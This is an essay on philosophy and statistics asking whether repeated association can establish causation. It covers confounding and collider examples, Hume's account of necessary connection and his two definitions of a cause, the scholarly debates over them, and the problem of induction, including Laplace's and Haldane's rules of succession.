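# Can repeated association establish causation, or does the inference rest on an intuition of necessary connection?

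## What is being asked when a cause is inferred from repetition?

People infer a cause from repetition when they observe that one kind of event keeps accompanying or following another and conclude that the first brings about the second. They do this daily, for example when they conclude that a food causes their stomach aches or that a switch controls a lamp. The justification for this inference has been disputed since the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) argued that experience shows only constant conjunction, in which every event of one kind is followed by one of another, and never a necessary connection, a tie by which the cause makes the effect happen. Psychologists have since studied how people form causal beliefs, and statisticians have studied when data support them.

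Suppose someone watches a barometer for 100 days and notes whether a storm follows.

| | Storm | No storm | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Barometer does not fall | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| All days | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The probability of a storm given a fall in the barometer needle, written P(storm | fall), is 27/30, or 0.9. Without a fall it is 7/70, or 0.1. Falls and storms are therefore associated, meaning that they occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, in which case storms would follow about 10 of the 30 falls. But forcing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. Someone who did this on 100 randomly chosen days would see about 34 storms, the same number as if they had left the needle alone. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storm. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used this case in 1969, and the Stanford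 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) presents it as a standard difficulty for anyone who equates causes with events that regularly come before their effects.

### What can lie behind an association

Call the two kinds of event A and B. Five explanations of an association between them are possible:

- A causes B. A phone fails whenever the weather is very humid, because damp gets into it. One failure might be a coincidence, as the University of Hong Kong's *Causal inferences*, a tutorial in critical thinking, points out, but regular failures make the humidity a more credible culprit.
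- B causes A. According to an old joke, nobody should diet, since everyone who diets is fat. Michael Abraham, a rabbi who writes on logic and philosophy, retells it in *Causality*: the weight leads to the diet.
- A and B have a common cause, a third factor that produces both. Young children with larger noses tend to be more intelligent, because they are older.
- The observer has selected the cases. Among successful film actors, the untalented ones tend to be good-looking, even if talent and looks have nothing to do with each other in the population at large.
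- The association is due to chance. Cheese consumption has risen and fallen in step with the number of people who die tangled in their bedsheets.

Selection is the least familiar of these. In an example from *Covariates*, a set of teaching notes on statistics, aspiring actors succeed if they are talented, good-looking or both. If there are 400 of them, 100 for each combination of talented or not and good-looking or not (the numbers are only for illustration), then 300 succeed. Among those 300, half of the talented are good-looking, but all of the untalented are, so talent and looks are associated among the successful even though they are unrelated in the full group. David Sackett found an association between locomotor and respiratory disease among hospital patients that was absent from the general population. The Catalog of Bias attributes it to the fact that either disease can put a person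 in hospital. Statisticians call success and hospital admission in these examples colliders, meaning variables that two other variables cause. Hernán and Monge Corella (2023) warn in *Selection bias due to conditioning on a collider* that both the design of a study and the later analysis can introduce this error.

Chance is easy to dismiss for the barometer. If the 34 storms were scattered at random over the 100 days, there would be less than a one in a hundred trillion chance of 27 or more landing on the 30 days with a fall. But that calculation assumes the days are independent, and weather often persists from one day to the next. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives an extreme example of how dependence between observations can mislead. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other, though neither affects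 the other and no common cause is apparent. A long record of two steady trends contains much less evidence than its length suggests.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1956 that when two events are genuinely correlated, either one causes the other or a common cause produces both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) reviews exceptions offered by critics, including Sober. Even where the principle holds, it does not determine which explanation is correct. The association between the barometer and storms holds in both directions. The probability that a fall came before a given storm is 27/34, or 0.79, compared with 3/66, or 0.05, for a day without a storm. The fall comes first, but it does not cause the storm.

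The possibilities are also not equally likely. Gwern, in *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, cites a 1987 study in which Fraker and Maynard compared ordinary statistical estimates of the effects of government jobs programmes with the results of randomised experiments. For one programme, none of 12 estimates came reasonably close to the experimental result, and for another, 4 of 12 did. Gwern speculates that this happens because the indirect links between two factors in a large network of causes far outnumber the direct ones. Two programmes are a small sample, but they are enough to discredit the idea that an observed association is probably causal unless someone finds a reason to doubt it.

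### Causing and predicting

A barometer is a good guide to whether to carry an umbrella, but moving its needle won't prevent a storm. Prediction needs only P(storm | fall), the frequency of storms on days when the needle happened to fall. A causal claim is about what would happen if someone set the needle, so that its usual causes no longer determined its position. Statisticians call this an intervention.

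The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) distinguishes association from causation by the comparison each requires. To measure association, one compares the people who happened to receive a treatment with those who did not. To measure causation, one compares the outcomes the whole population would have if everyone were treated with those it would have if no one were. No one can observe both sets of outcomes, since each person is either treated or not.

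Prediction and causation can point in opposite directions. Suppose aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years, but doctors prescribe it mainly to people at high risk of cardiovascular death, so that those who take it die one and a half times as often as those who do not. A life insurer who knows only that an applicant takes aspirin would be right to expect an earlier death, but a doctor who withheld aspirin for that reason would double patients' risk of dying within five years.

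Abraham points out that Wednesday always follows Tuesday, and anyone can predict one from the other with certainty, yet nobody thinks that Tuesday produces Wednesday. He concludes that causation involves production as well as order in time and a conditional link. He also says that statisticians care only about prediction. That is no longer a fair description of the field, since *Causal Inference* is an entire textbook on the difference between prediction and causation, but his point about production does not depend on that claim.

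### Kinds of event and single events

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives "Drowsy driving causes crashes" as an example of type causation, which relates kinds of event, and "The drought caused the famine" as an example of token causation, which relates particular events. Repetition bears directly on claims about kinds because only kinds of event can repeat, whereas a particular drought happens once.

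Knowing that one kind of event causes another does not always tell us what caused a particular case. Reichenbach imagined a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. Suppose the food is tainted on a tenth of nights, and that each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17 per cent of nights, and both are ill on 7.3 per cent, against 2.9 per cent if their illnesses were unrelated. Tainted food explains this association. But on a particular night when both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is only about 0.88, because the two sometimes fall ill separately.

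An average effect of zero can also hide effects on individuals. *Causal Inference* describes an invented population of 20 relatives of Zeus, of whom ten would die if all received a heart transplant and ten would die if none did. On average the transplant makes no difference, yet it would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die.

Causal loops exist only among kinds of events or states. Depression can lower self-esteem and low self-esteem can deepen depression, but no episode of depression causes the loss of self-esteem that led to it.

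Philosophers disagree about whether causal laws or single instances of causation are more basic. Some hold that a causal law merely generalises over single instances, and they can treat repetition as no more than a sign of causation. Others hold that one event causes another only because some law covers the pair, so they will think that repetition reveals what makes the single case causal.

### Three questions in one

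Asking whether repeated association establishes causation raises at least three questions. The first is whether causation is only a regular sequence or something more, such as production or a necessary connection. The second is what justifies a causal claim, and the third is where the idea of a cause comes from. Arguments in this area often move from one question to another without notice.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Hume thought that people who have met a constant conjunction often enough come to feel certain that it will continue, and that they get their idea of necessity from this feeling. This origin doesn't show that causes exist only in the mind, because an idea that comes from a feeling can still be true of things outside the mind. *What Hume Really Thought about Causation*, a summary of his theory, attributes to him the view that whether A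 causes B is an objective matter of fact, often open to investigation.

The belief in causes could be natural, or even innate, and still be false. The textbook chapter *Causation* compares it to a child's belief about colour. Children take the redness of a tomato to be a quality spread over its skin, but according to physics the skin only has a power to absorb some light and reflect the rest.

A theory of what causation is does not settle how anyone could know about it. If A's causing B consists in every A being followed by a B, an observer who has seen only some A's still needs induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, to conclude that A causes B. The philosopher Huw Price has argued that if causation is instead a further relation, over and above such sequences, causal beliefs could never be justified. *Causation* questions this, since physicists have good grounds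 for believing in mass, charge and quarks without reducing them to observations. The reply is sound but incomplete, because someone who takes causation to be a further relation must still explain why the fact that B's always follow A's is evidence for that relation.

A good justification for a causal claim does not settle what the claim means. Two doctors can accept the same aspirin trial and prescribe the drug to the same patients, even if one believes that aspirin produces its effect by necessity and the other believes that "produces" means only that the drug regularly works.

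The causal principle, that every event has some cause, is a further claim easily confused with these. A person can be certain that every storm has a cause and still mistakenly think a falling barometer causes storms.

### What "intuition" means here

In this debate, an intuition is a judgement that seems true to a person without inference or sensory evidence. Writers use the word for at least two states of mind, and sometimes for a third that is closer to perception.

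In the strictest sense, intuition means rational insight. Anyone who understands the claim that no square has five sides can see that it must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) reports George Bealer's view that intuitions of this sort present their content as necessary, unlike hunches about physics. Particular causal claims do poorly by this standard, since we can easily imagine the pressure dropping and the sky staying clear. The causal principle is a more promising candidate for rational insight.

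Intuition can also mean an instinctive conviction, formed without conscious reasoning, as when an experienced nurse judges at once that a newborn has an infection. Such convictions can be very reliable, but they may come from repeated experience. In that case they are not an alternative to repeated association, and they can hardly serve as independent support for what it suggested.

Ichien and Cheng (2021), in *Revisiting Hume*, observe that people who watch a moving ball hit a stationary one feel that they directly see the first launch the second. The vividness of this causal impression does not show that it is correct. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other after the viewer has measured both and found them equal. According to *Intuition [addendum]*, the older philosophical use of "intuition" included some sensory appearances of this sort, but most philosophers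 now reserve the word for intellectual ones.

Abraham's position does not fit neatly into any of the three. He holds that people have a non-sensory faculty that grasps causality in the world, which he calls the "eyes of the intellect", a phrase borrowed from Maimonides. This sounds like rational insight, but he concedes that the faculty's judgments are not certain and treats it as a cognitive instrument to be trusted until there is reason not to. He therefore needs to show that the faculty is reliable, or at least that the burden of proof lies with those who doubt it.

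### The two answers

The argument that repetition is enough to establish causation begins from practice. In an exchange with Abraham, also titled *Causality*, a reader objects that each of us confirms causal expectations millions of times a day, so causation is as well proved as anything could be. This objection is stronger than it looks, because the only evidence anyone has ever had for a causal claim is what followed what in various circumstances, including those people bring about themselves. If a hidden tie would make no difference to any of those sequences, there is nothing more for evidence to establish.

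The opposing case is that repetition establishes only a frequency, and more repetition only makes the estimate of it more precise. After a million days the barometer's figures would still be 0.9 and 0.1, and they could be exactly the same in a world where falling needles caused storms. People's reason for attributing storms to the pressure rather than the needle must therefore come from something other than repetition. Abraham replies to his reader that the daily successes prove correlation but not actual causation, and he thinks intuition supplies the rest.

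The second argument shows that the barometer record needs a supplement, but not that the supplement is an intuition. A person can find out whether the needle affects the weather by pushing it down on a fine day and waiting, which takes no special insight. Abraham could answer that the push and the fine weather after it are just one more sequence of events, and that anyone who reads them as a test of causes must already have the idea of a cause.

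## What did Hume find when he looked for the connection between cause and effect?

Hume wanted to know what the idea of a cause contains and where people get it. He gave his answer at length in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and more briefly in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), both available on the website Hume Texts Online. He thought the question mattered because causation is the only relation that allows people to reason from what they observe to what they do not. Someone who hears a key turning downstairs can conclude that another person is at the door only because they take the sound to have a cause.

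Hume begins with a pair of events that anyone would call cause and effect. Two relations between them are easy to find. The events are contiguous (next to each other in space and time), and the cause comes before the effect, a point Hume argues for separately. But one thing can be right beside another and come just before it without causing it. People also suppose that a cause and its effect have a necessary connection, which Hume considers far more important than the other two relations. Most of his discussion is a search for this connection.

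### Tracing an idea to its source

Hume's method depends on a theory about where ideas come from. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, which opens the *Treatise*, he divides the contents of the mind into impressions, which are sensations and feelings as people first have them, and ideas, the fainter versions that occur in thinking. People can make up complex ideas, such as a city with golden pavements and ruby walls, but Hume argues that the simple ideas they combine, such as particular colours, all copy earlier impressions. Scholars call this the copy principle. Hume uses it to examine obscure words by looking for the impression behind the idea. If he finds none, he suspects that the word has no clear meaning.

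Hume's evidence is that every simple idea he considers has an impression that resembles it, and that the impression always comes first. People born blind have no ideas of colour, and nobody knows what a pineapple tastes like without having tasted one. He admits one exception. A person who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. He thinks this case is too unusual to matter.

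Hume's copy principle is a generalisation from experience, and by his own account not a perfect one. It is also a causal claim, which he supports by repeated association. He argues that impressions and ideas have gone together too often for chance to explain, so one kind must depend on the other. He evidently thought that repetition could be evidence of causes, but he doubted that people understand what they are claiming when they draw a causal conclusion from it.

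### One collision and one act of will

When one billiard ball rolls into another, the second ball moves. According to Hume in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, a section of the *Enquiry*, people see only these two events, and nothing that binds the second to the first. If people could perceive the power of the first ball, they could tell what it would do just by looking at it, even if they had never seen a collision. But as far as someone who has never seen one knows, the first ball might bounce back, or both might stop dead.

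Helen Beebee (2014), in *Hume and the Problem of Causation*, points out that Hume makes two claims here but argues only for the second. The first is that a single observation shows no tie of any kind between cause and effect. The second is that it shows no feature of the cause from which an observer could deduce the effect. A person might see the first ball push the second and still have been unable to predict it, just as one can't see that a rope ties a dog to a lamppost until both ends are in view. Beebee thinks Hume mainly needed the claim about deduction, since he wanted to explain how people infer effects they have not yet seen. That's fair, but it leaves room for Elizabeth Anscombe's view, from 1971, that people do have a sensory impression of causation.

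Hume argues that people are not directly aware of causal power even in their own actions. When they decide to raise an arm and it goes up, they may feel that they know directly what raised it, but they know only that the movement follows the decision. People learn by experience that they can move their fingers at will but not their livers. If they were aware of the power itself, they would know why it reaches the fingers but not the liver. The will also moves the arm only by acting on nerves and muscles, about which most people know very little, and Hume thinks that nobody can be aware of a power without knowing what it does.

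His most vivid example is a man whose arm has suddenly become paralysed. When the man tries to move it, he is as conscious of a power to do so as a healthy person would be, but he has no such power. Hume says that "consciousness never deceives", and concludes that the healthy person isn't conscious of a power either. This is less convincing than the argument about fingers and livers. An opponent could say that the healthy person really is aware of a power while the paralysed man only seems to be, just as one traveller sees an oasis and another sees a mirage. Hume needs his premise about consciousness to rule this out, and he doesn't defend it.

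Hume also considers whether the idea of power comes from the feeling of effort, as in pushing a heavy door. He answers that we ascribe power to things that make no effort, including lifeless objects, and that without experience we could not know from the feeling what would follow it. But in 1756 he added that this feeling does enter into the ordinary, inaccurate idea of power.

Some followers of Descartes, such as Nicolas Malebranche, agreed that we perceive no power in bodies and concluded that God produces every movement. Hume replies that if all ideas copy impressions and no impression contains power, people have no idea of power in God's case either.

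Hume writes at the end of his search, "All events seem entirely loose and separate." He hesitates to conclude that words like "power" and "necessity" are meaningless, though this appears to follow. He thinks it more likely that people have misapplied these words than that they never meant anything by them.

### What repetition adds

Someone who has seen only one collision between two balls has no idea of a necessary connection, but people who have seen many say that one ball made the other move. This is puzzling because the hundredth collision is just like the first, so if the first gave no impression of power, the rest should give none either.

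In the *Treatise* section *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, Hume reasons that repetition must either reveal or produce something new. Repeated collisions of billiard balls reveal nothing new in the balls, since each collision resembles the others. They also produce nothing new in the balls, because a collision today is entirely independent of one a year ago. Repetition changes only the observer, who after enough collisions sees one ball approaching another and thinks of the second ball's movement and expects it. Hume calls this transition a "determination of the mind" and holds that people feel it. The feeling is the impression he was looking for, and the idea of necessity is a copy of it.

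Hume concludes that necessity is "something, that exists in the mind, not in objects". He expects readers to find this absurd because the mind has a "great propensity to spread itself on external objects". People attribute to things what those things make them feel, much as they imagine that a smell is located in the object that gives it off. Hume also considers the objection that causes would go on working if there were nobody to think about them. He agrees that events would still follow one another in the same regular patterns, but denies that anyone has a clear idea of a further tie between them.

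The argument that repetition reveals nothing seems open to an objection. A hundred rolls can show that a die is loaded, even though no roll affects another and none looks unusual, so a hundred collisions might likewise show that there is a power in the balls. Hume's answer is that reasoning can't supply new ideas. Someone who infers that a die is loaded already knows what it is for one side to be heavier, but someone with no idea of power could not acquire it by inferring that power exists. His argument is therefore about the origin of the idea, and it does not show that repetition is poor evidence of a necessary connection for a person who already has the idea from another source. So it matters a great deal to Hume that there are no innate ideas, and for this he relies mostly on the copy principle and the agreement of his contemporaries.

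Practice might also help people notice what was already there. A trainee radiologist gradually learns to see fractures in X-rays that at first looked like grey blurs. Hume assumes that nothing like this happens with collisions. His prediction test gives this assumption some support, since even an expert can't deduce the outcome of a collision from how the balls look, but as Beebee noted, the test bears only on deduction.

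### Two definitions of a cause

Hume concludes by defining a cause in two ways. In the *Treatise* they amount to this:

- The regularity definition: A causes B if A comes before B and next to it, and everything like A stands in the same relations to something like B.
- The inference definition: A causes B if A comes before B and next to it, and the two are so united in the mind that the thought of A leads to the thought of B, and the sight of A to a livelier idea of B, which for Hume means belief in it.

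In the *Enquiry*, Hume leaves out contiguity. He also restates the regularity definition "in other words", as meaning that if the first object had not existed, the second would not have existed either. This is a different claim, because even if barometer needles fell before every storm, storms would still occur without barometers.

Something can be a cause by one of the two definitions but not the other. Suppose a certain kind of leak on the ocean floor is always followed by a certain chemical reaction, but no one has ever observed either. The leak is a cause by the regularity definition but not by the inference definition. Now suppose a man has eaten oysters three times and been ill each time. The sight of another oyster makes him expect illness, so for him oysters satisfy the inference definition. But they don't satisfy the regularity definition, because most people eat oysters without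 harm.

Don Garrett, whose view Beebee discusses, reconciles the definitions by supposing that the mind in question belongs to an ideal observer, who sees only representative samples. The definitions then agree only because this observer never meets a misleading run of cases. Beebee suggests instead that Hume is describing two ways in which people reach causal judgements, by comparing events and by habit. The Hume scholar Peter Millican (2024), in *Hume as Regularity Theorist—After All!*, thinks that the inference definition explains where the idea of a cause comes from, while the regularity definition specifies when to apply it. He finds a parallel in Hume's ethics, where one definition of virtue refers to the approval that people feel and another to the useful or agreeable qualities that earn it. On Millican's view the man is wrong about oysters, which fits well with Hume's remarks elsewhere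 that wise people correct their habits of thought by general rules.

### Is the account circular?

In the inference definition, one idea "determines the mind" to form another. "Determines" is a causal word, so the definition appears to be circular.

Hume anticipates something close to this and applies his theory to the mind itself. The sight of A causes the lively idea of B, and the necessary connection between them is another felt transition, this time in a person thinking about those two mental events. He adds that we understand what unites two thoughts no better than what unites the movements of two billiard balls.

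This leads to a regress, since the new transition also happens in a mind and one can ask about its causes too. The regress does not harm Hume's account of how people acquire the idea, because the transition has to happen but nobody has to recognise it as causal first, just as a child can catch a cold without having the concept of an infection. It would be a serious problem for a definition of "cause" unless someone could describe the transition without causal words. Hume can do that by saying that thoughts of B regularly follow thoughts of A. But then the inference definition relies on the regularity definition, which is a further reason to treat the regularity definition as more basic.

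Edward Craig made a more damaging criticism in 1987, which Millican reports. Hume rejects one candidate after another for the impression of power because it would not enable anyone to predict an effect without experience. The felt transition fails that test too. A defender can say that Hume claims only that we have a certain feeling, not that we perceive a power at work in our own thoughts. But the defender would still have to explain why a copy of that feeling is an idea of necessity and not just an idea of expecting something.

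In 2007 Millican proposed that the impression of necessary connection is a person's awareness of making an inference. Calling two events necessarily connected would then mean that one can be inferred from the other. This makes better sense of the idea of necessity, but Millican now thinks it improves on Hume's theory instead of interpreting it, because Hume keeps describing the impression as a feeling. The step from that feeling to the idea of necessity is the weakest in Hume's argument.

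### Rules for judging causes

"Any thing may produce any thing," Hume writes in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, meaning that nobody can rule out a cause before consulting experience. The section sets out eight rules for finding out which things really are causes:

1. A cause lies next to its effect, both in space and in time.
2. The cause comes before the effect.
3. There must be a constant union between them.
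4. The same cause always produces the same effect, and the same effect never comes from a different cause.
5. If different things produce the same effect, they do so by some quality that they share.
6. If similar things produce different effects, the reason lies in something that differs between them.
7. If an effect increases or decreases with its cause, both have parts, and each part of the cause produces a part of the effect.
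8. If something exists for a time in its complete state without producing an effect, it is not the sole cause of that effect.

The barometer example shows how these rules go beyond counting. Storms did not follow every fall in the barometer, so there was no constant union. Hume thinks ordinary people attribute such exceptions to chance, while careful inquirers look for hidden interfering causes. A fall that someone forces by hand looks the same as a natural one, but storms don't usually follow it. By the sixth rule, this difference in outcome comes from a difference between the two cases, and the obvious candidate is air pressure.

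The fourth rule matters most, because without it a difference in the effects would not imply a difference in the causes. Hume believes people learn this rule from experience, and whether experience can justify it is the problem of induction.

This rule also helps with a difficulty for Hume's psychology. He holds that causal beliefs come from habit and that one instance can't create a habit, yet earlier in the *Treatise* (1.3.8) he accepts that one experiment can reveal a cause if the experimenter carefully removes everything irrelevant. He replies that the experimenter has seen this particular effect only once but has millions of experiences supporting the general principle that like causes have like effects, and the habit formed by those experiences extends to the new case. A chemist who sees an unfamiliar powder turn a flame green expects it to do so again because so many other substances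 have behaved consistently. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* connects such single experiments with the fourth rule.

But in the *Enquiry*, Hume says it would be rash to judge the whole course of nature from one experiment, however accurate. He may have in mind an observer with no other evidence, whereas the experimenter in the *Treatise* has a lifetime's experience. That would remove the conflict, though he doesn't explain it this way.

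If the *Treatise* is right, even Hume's theory allows a causal conclusion without repetition of the particular pair of events. The conclusion still requires a great deal of repetition elsewhere, and a judgement about which circumstances are irrelevant. That judgement is itself about causes, and it too has to come from experience.

### What did Hume think causes are?

Scholars disagree about whether Hume believed causation is anything more than regular succession. The answer determines whether, on his theory, repetition without exceptions would be causation or only a sign of it.

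The traditional view is that Hume was a regularity theorist. By the time Millican wrote, this view had gone out of fashion, and Beebee had said there was an "almost total lack of evidence in its favour". Millican replies by examining how Hume uses his definitions after stating them. The eight rules concern only regularities. Later in the *Treatise*, Hume argues that matter and motion can cause thought, because constantly conjoined objects are "upon that account only to be regarded as causes and effects". He also gives two definitions of necessity that match his definitions of cause, and one consists only of constant conjunction. So the claim that necessity exists in the mind is not his only account of it.

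Millican lists 20 passages of this sort. Beebee's 2006 book on the subject quotes only the two that state the regularity definition, but it quotes 30 times from the ten paragraphs, out of more than 1,300 in the *Treatise*, that put necessity in the mind. Hume left out most of their extreme language when he wrote the *Enquiry*. The count shows that scholars had neglected relevant evidence, but the ten paragraphs are still important because they are the climax of Hume's search. Millican tries to discount them as exaggerations that Hume came to regret. He admits that Hume never gives a compelling argument for moving from a feeling in the mind to a regularity in the world.

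The sceptical realists, including John Wright (1983) and Galen Strawson (1989), think Hume believed in real causal powers whose nature we can't know. Hume writes in the *Enquiry* that the force which drives the universe "is entirely concealed from us", and Strawson examines about 60 passages that seem to refer to such powers. On this interpretation, Hume's definitions describe only as much of causation as we can grasp, which would explain why he calls them "drawn from circumstances foreign to the cause". But in the *Treatise* Hume says he is happy to allow that objects have unknown qualities, and that calling them powers will be "of little consequence to the world". He also says there that we can never have reason to believe in something we can form no idea of.

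Simon Blackburn proposed a third interpretation, often called projectivism, in 1990. Once people have seen enough collisions, they start to expect the second ball to move. When they call the first ball's impact a cause, they express this readiness to infer rather than describe an extra feature of the world. Such judgements can still be correct or incorrect, just as Hume thinks there are standards of taste even though beauty exists only in the mind. Beebee concedes that there is almost no direct textual evidence that Hume held this view, and that a philosopher of his time could hardly have formulated it. The interpretation is attractive because it lets Hume consistently hold three views he seems to hold: that ideas can't represent what we have never experienced, that necessary connection is essential to causation, and that ordinary causal talk is in good order. Millican favoured this interpretation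 in 2007 but now objects that Hume introduces the mind's tendency to "spread itself" on objects in order to explain a mistake. And when Hume contrasts reason with taste in his moral philosophy, he places judgements about means and ends under reason, which discovers objects "as they really stand in nature".

Beebee suggests that the dispute has lasted because Hume wasn't much interested in the issues that divide his interpreters. They all agree that he thought causes could be discovered only by experience, and she thinks his arguments against his opponents arguably need little more. His discussion of free will is hard to reconcile with this view. He argues that human actions are as necessary as the movements of matter, because motives and actions go together regularly and people infer one from the other. Philosophers such as Samuel Clarke held that matter is subject to a stronger kind of necessity.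 Hume challenges them to show that we have any idea of this stronger necessity, and claims they can't. If he had believed in an unknown power in matter, beyond regularity and inference, Clarke could have replied that human actions lack it.

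## Does past repetition justify expecting the same in the next case?

Hume's fourth rule for judging causes is that the same cause always produces the same effect. He thought people learn this from experience, just as they learn that bread nourishes them, but their experience covers only past cases. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, section 4 of the *Enquiry*, he asks what justifies expecting the next loaf to nourish us because earlier loaves did. Philosophers call this the problem of induction.

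### Hume's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, by the philosopher Leah Henderson, sets out Hume's argument premise by premise. Slightly shortened, it runs as follows:

1. Anyone who expects the next loaf to nourish because earlier loaves did takes it for granted that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. This is the uniformity principle.
2. An argument for the uniformity principle must rest either on reasoning alone or on experience.
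3. Reasoning alone can prove only what nobody can conceive to be false, and anyone can conceive of a change in the course of nature.
4. Every argument from experience takes the uniformity principle for granted.
5. An argument that takes a principle for granted cannot support it.
6. So there is no argument for the uniformity principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the earlier loaves to the next one.

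Hume supports the third premise by imagining something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire, which involves no contradiction. The premise is sound as far as certainty goes, but it leaves open whether reasoning alone could prove that the next case will *probably* resemble the earlier ones. Replies from probability theory try to show that it can.

The obvious objection to the fourth premise is that induction works. People have relied on it all their lives, and it has mostly served them well. But this is a fact about the past, and to expect induction to keep working because it has worked so far is itself an induction. Hidden powers don't help either. Hume, in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of the *Treatise*, allows for the sake of argument that past loaves nourished people by some power. He then asks why the next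 loaf, which merely looks the same, should have that power too. (Kant, and those who think people can grasp a necessary connection, would resist the argument at this point.)

Some philosophers, including James Van Cleve and David Papineau, reject the fifth premise. Someone who argues that most inductions have succeeded, and so most inductions succeed, uses induction only as a rule of inference and does not assume the conclusion as a premise. Deduction is in the same position, since nobody can justify it to a person who refuses to make deductive inferences. But bad rules can be defended in the same way. A counterinductivist always expects the opposite of what has usually happened. Her predictions have mostly failed, so by her own rule she concludes that they will mostly succeed. Henderson, in the 2018 version of *The Problem of Induction*, reports Papineau's answer that the argument was never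 meant to persuade such people and only checks that our beliefs are consistent. That is a fair description of what it achieves, but induction and counterinduction both pass this check, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### What the argument does and does not conclude

Hume's argument does not show that the next loaf will fail to nourish, or that it is as likely to poison people as to feed them. Hume also does not recommend that people stop making inductions. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he writes, but as a philosopher he asks what the inference is founded on.

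Hume's argument goes well beyond the familiar point that inductions sometimes fail. Sextus Empiricus, an ancient sceptic, had already observed that a survey of some cases may miss an exception, reporting that most animals move the lower jaw but the crocodile moves the upper one. A person can accept this and still think that a thousand nourishing loaves make it very likely that the next will nourish. If Hume is right, no argument supports even this claim about what is likely.

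Concluding that inductions are unjustified requires the further premise that an inference is justified only if some chain of reasoning supports it. Scholars disagree about whether Hume accepted this premise. Don Garrett and David Owen think he was making the psychological claim that habit, not reasoning, leads people to expect future loaves to resemble past ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, almost nobody before the twentieth century thought that Hume had raised a sceptical problem about induction.

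The sceptical problem is worth taking seriously whether or not it was Hume's. Bertrand Russell imagined a person whose habits of mind don't follow the rules of induction. If habit is the only support for induction, we can criticise this person only for thinking differently from most people.

### Can probability close the gap?

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, gave the best-known probabilistic answer in the eighteenth century. Applied to bread, it assumes that every loaf has the same unknown chance of nourishing, regardless of what the other loaves do. It also assumes that, before any evidence, every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call such a starting assignment a prior.

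If each loaf has a chance θ of nourishing, the probability that 100 loaves in a row nourish is θ multiplied by itself 100 times. This is about 0.37 for θ = 0.99 and practically zero for θ = 0.5. Averaged over all values of θ, weighted equally, it is 1/101. The average probability that 101 loaves in a row nourish is likewise 1/102. Dividing 1/102 by 1/101 gives the probability that the next loaf will nourish, given that 100 already have, which is 101/102, or about 0.99.

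Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of another success after *n* successes and no failures is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The probability that the next *m* cases all succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which shrinks as *m* grows. After 100 successes, the probability that the next 1,000 cases all succeed is 101/1,101, or about 0.09. However long the record, the probability that every future case will succeed is zero.

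Augustus De Morgan worked through this case in 1847, as Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau recount in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023). He accepted the odds of 1,000 to 101 against, although he admitted that they conflict with what people believe. He attributed this to people also drawing on other knowledge, such as a belief, based on very wide experience, that nature follows uniform laws.

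In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane built such a belief into the prior. He gave a probability of one half to the hypothesis that there is an exceptionless law, and spread the other half evenly over all possible chances, as Laplace had done. The results after 100 successes are very different:

| Cases still to come | All succeed, by Laplace's prior | All succeed, by Haldane's prior |
|---|---|---|
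| 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.999 |
| 101 | 0.500 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.991 |
| Every future case | 0 | 0.990 |

Haldane's figures are much closer to what people believe about bread. But both columns describe the same 100 loaves, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. Someone who began by giving the law one chance in a million would, after 100 successes, give it only about one chance in 10,000. The statistician Harold Jeffreys took the same approach, and Costa (2025) says in *From Hume to Jaynes* that it "solves the arithmetic but not the logic", because nothing in the data determines how much probability to give the law at the start.

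Some priors make it impossible to learn from experience. Laplace spread his belief evenly over the possible chances of success. Someone could instead spread it evenly over the possible sequences of successes and failures, so that 101 successes in a row are exactly as likely as 100 successes followed by a failure. After 100 successes, this person would still give the next success a probability of one half. Both priors seem to express no opinion, and both obey the laws of probability, but only Laplace's supports induction.

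Laplace also assumed that the chance stays the same from loaf to loaf, so the order of successes and failures doesn't matter. Henderson points out that this assumption is a natural way to put Hume's uniformity principle into mathematical form. Laplace's result therefore shows how strongly someone who already accepts a version of the principle should expect the next success, but it doesn't prove the principle.

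Costa follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated probability as an extension of logic to incomplete information, and argues that the problem of induction dissolves once we ask only that people revise their beliefs consistently. But the person who always answers one half is consistent too. Consistency determines what people should conclude from their starting assumptions, as deductive logic does, but not whether they should start with Laplace's assumptions or that person's.

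### A calculation without a prior

Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) propose a method that avoids the choice of prior in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*. They give each candidate chance a degree of possibility, from 0 to 1, that measures how well it fits the record. This degree is the probability, if the candidate were correct, of a result that fits it at least as badly as the actual one.

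Suppose that ten trials have produced ten successes. If the chance of success on each trial is 0.9, the probability of this result is 0.35. Results of seven or fewer successes fit 0.9 even worse, and their combined probability is 0.07. The possibility of 0.9 is the sum of these two probabilities, 0.42. Repeating this calculation for every candidate chance and discarding those with a possibility of 0.05 or less leaves the chances from 0.733 to 1. This procedure wrongly discards the true chance at most 5 per cent of the time.

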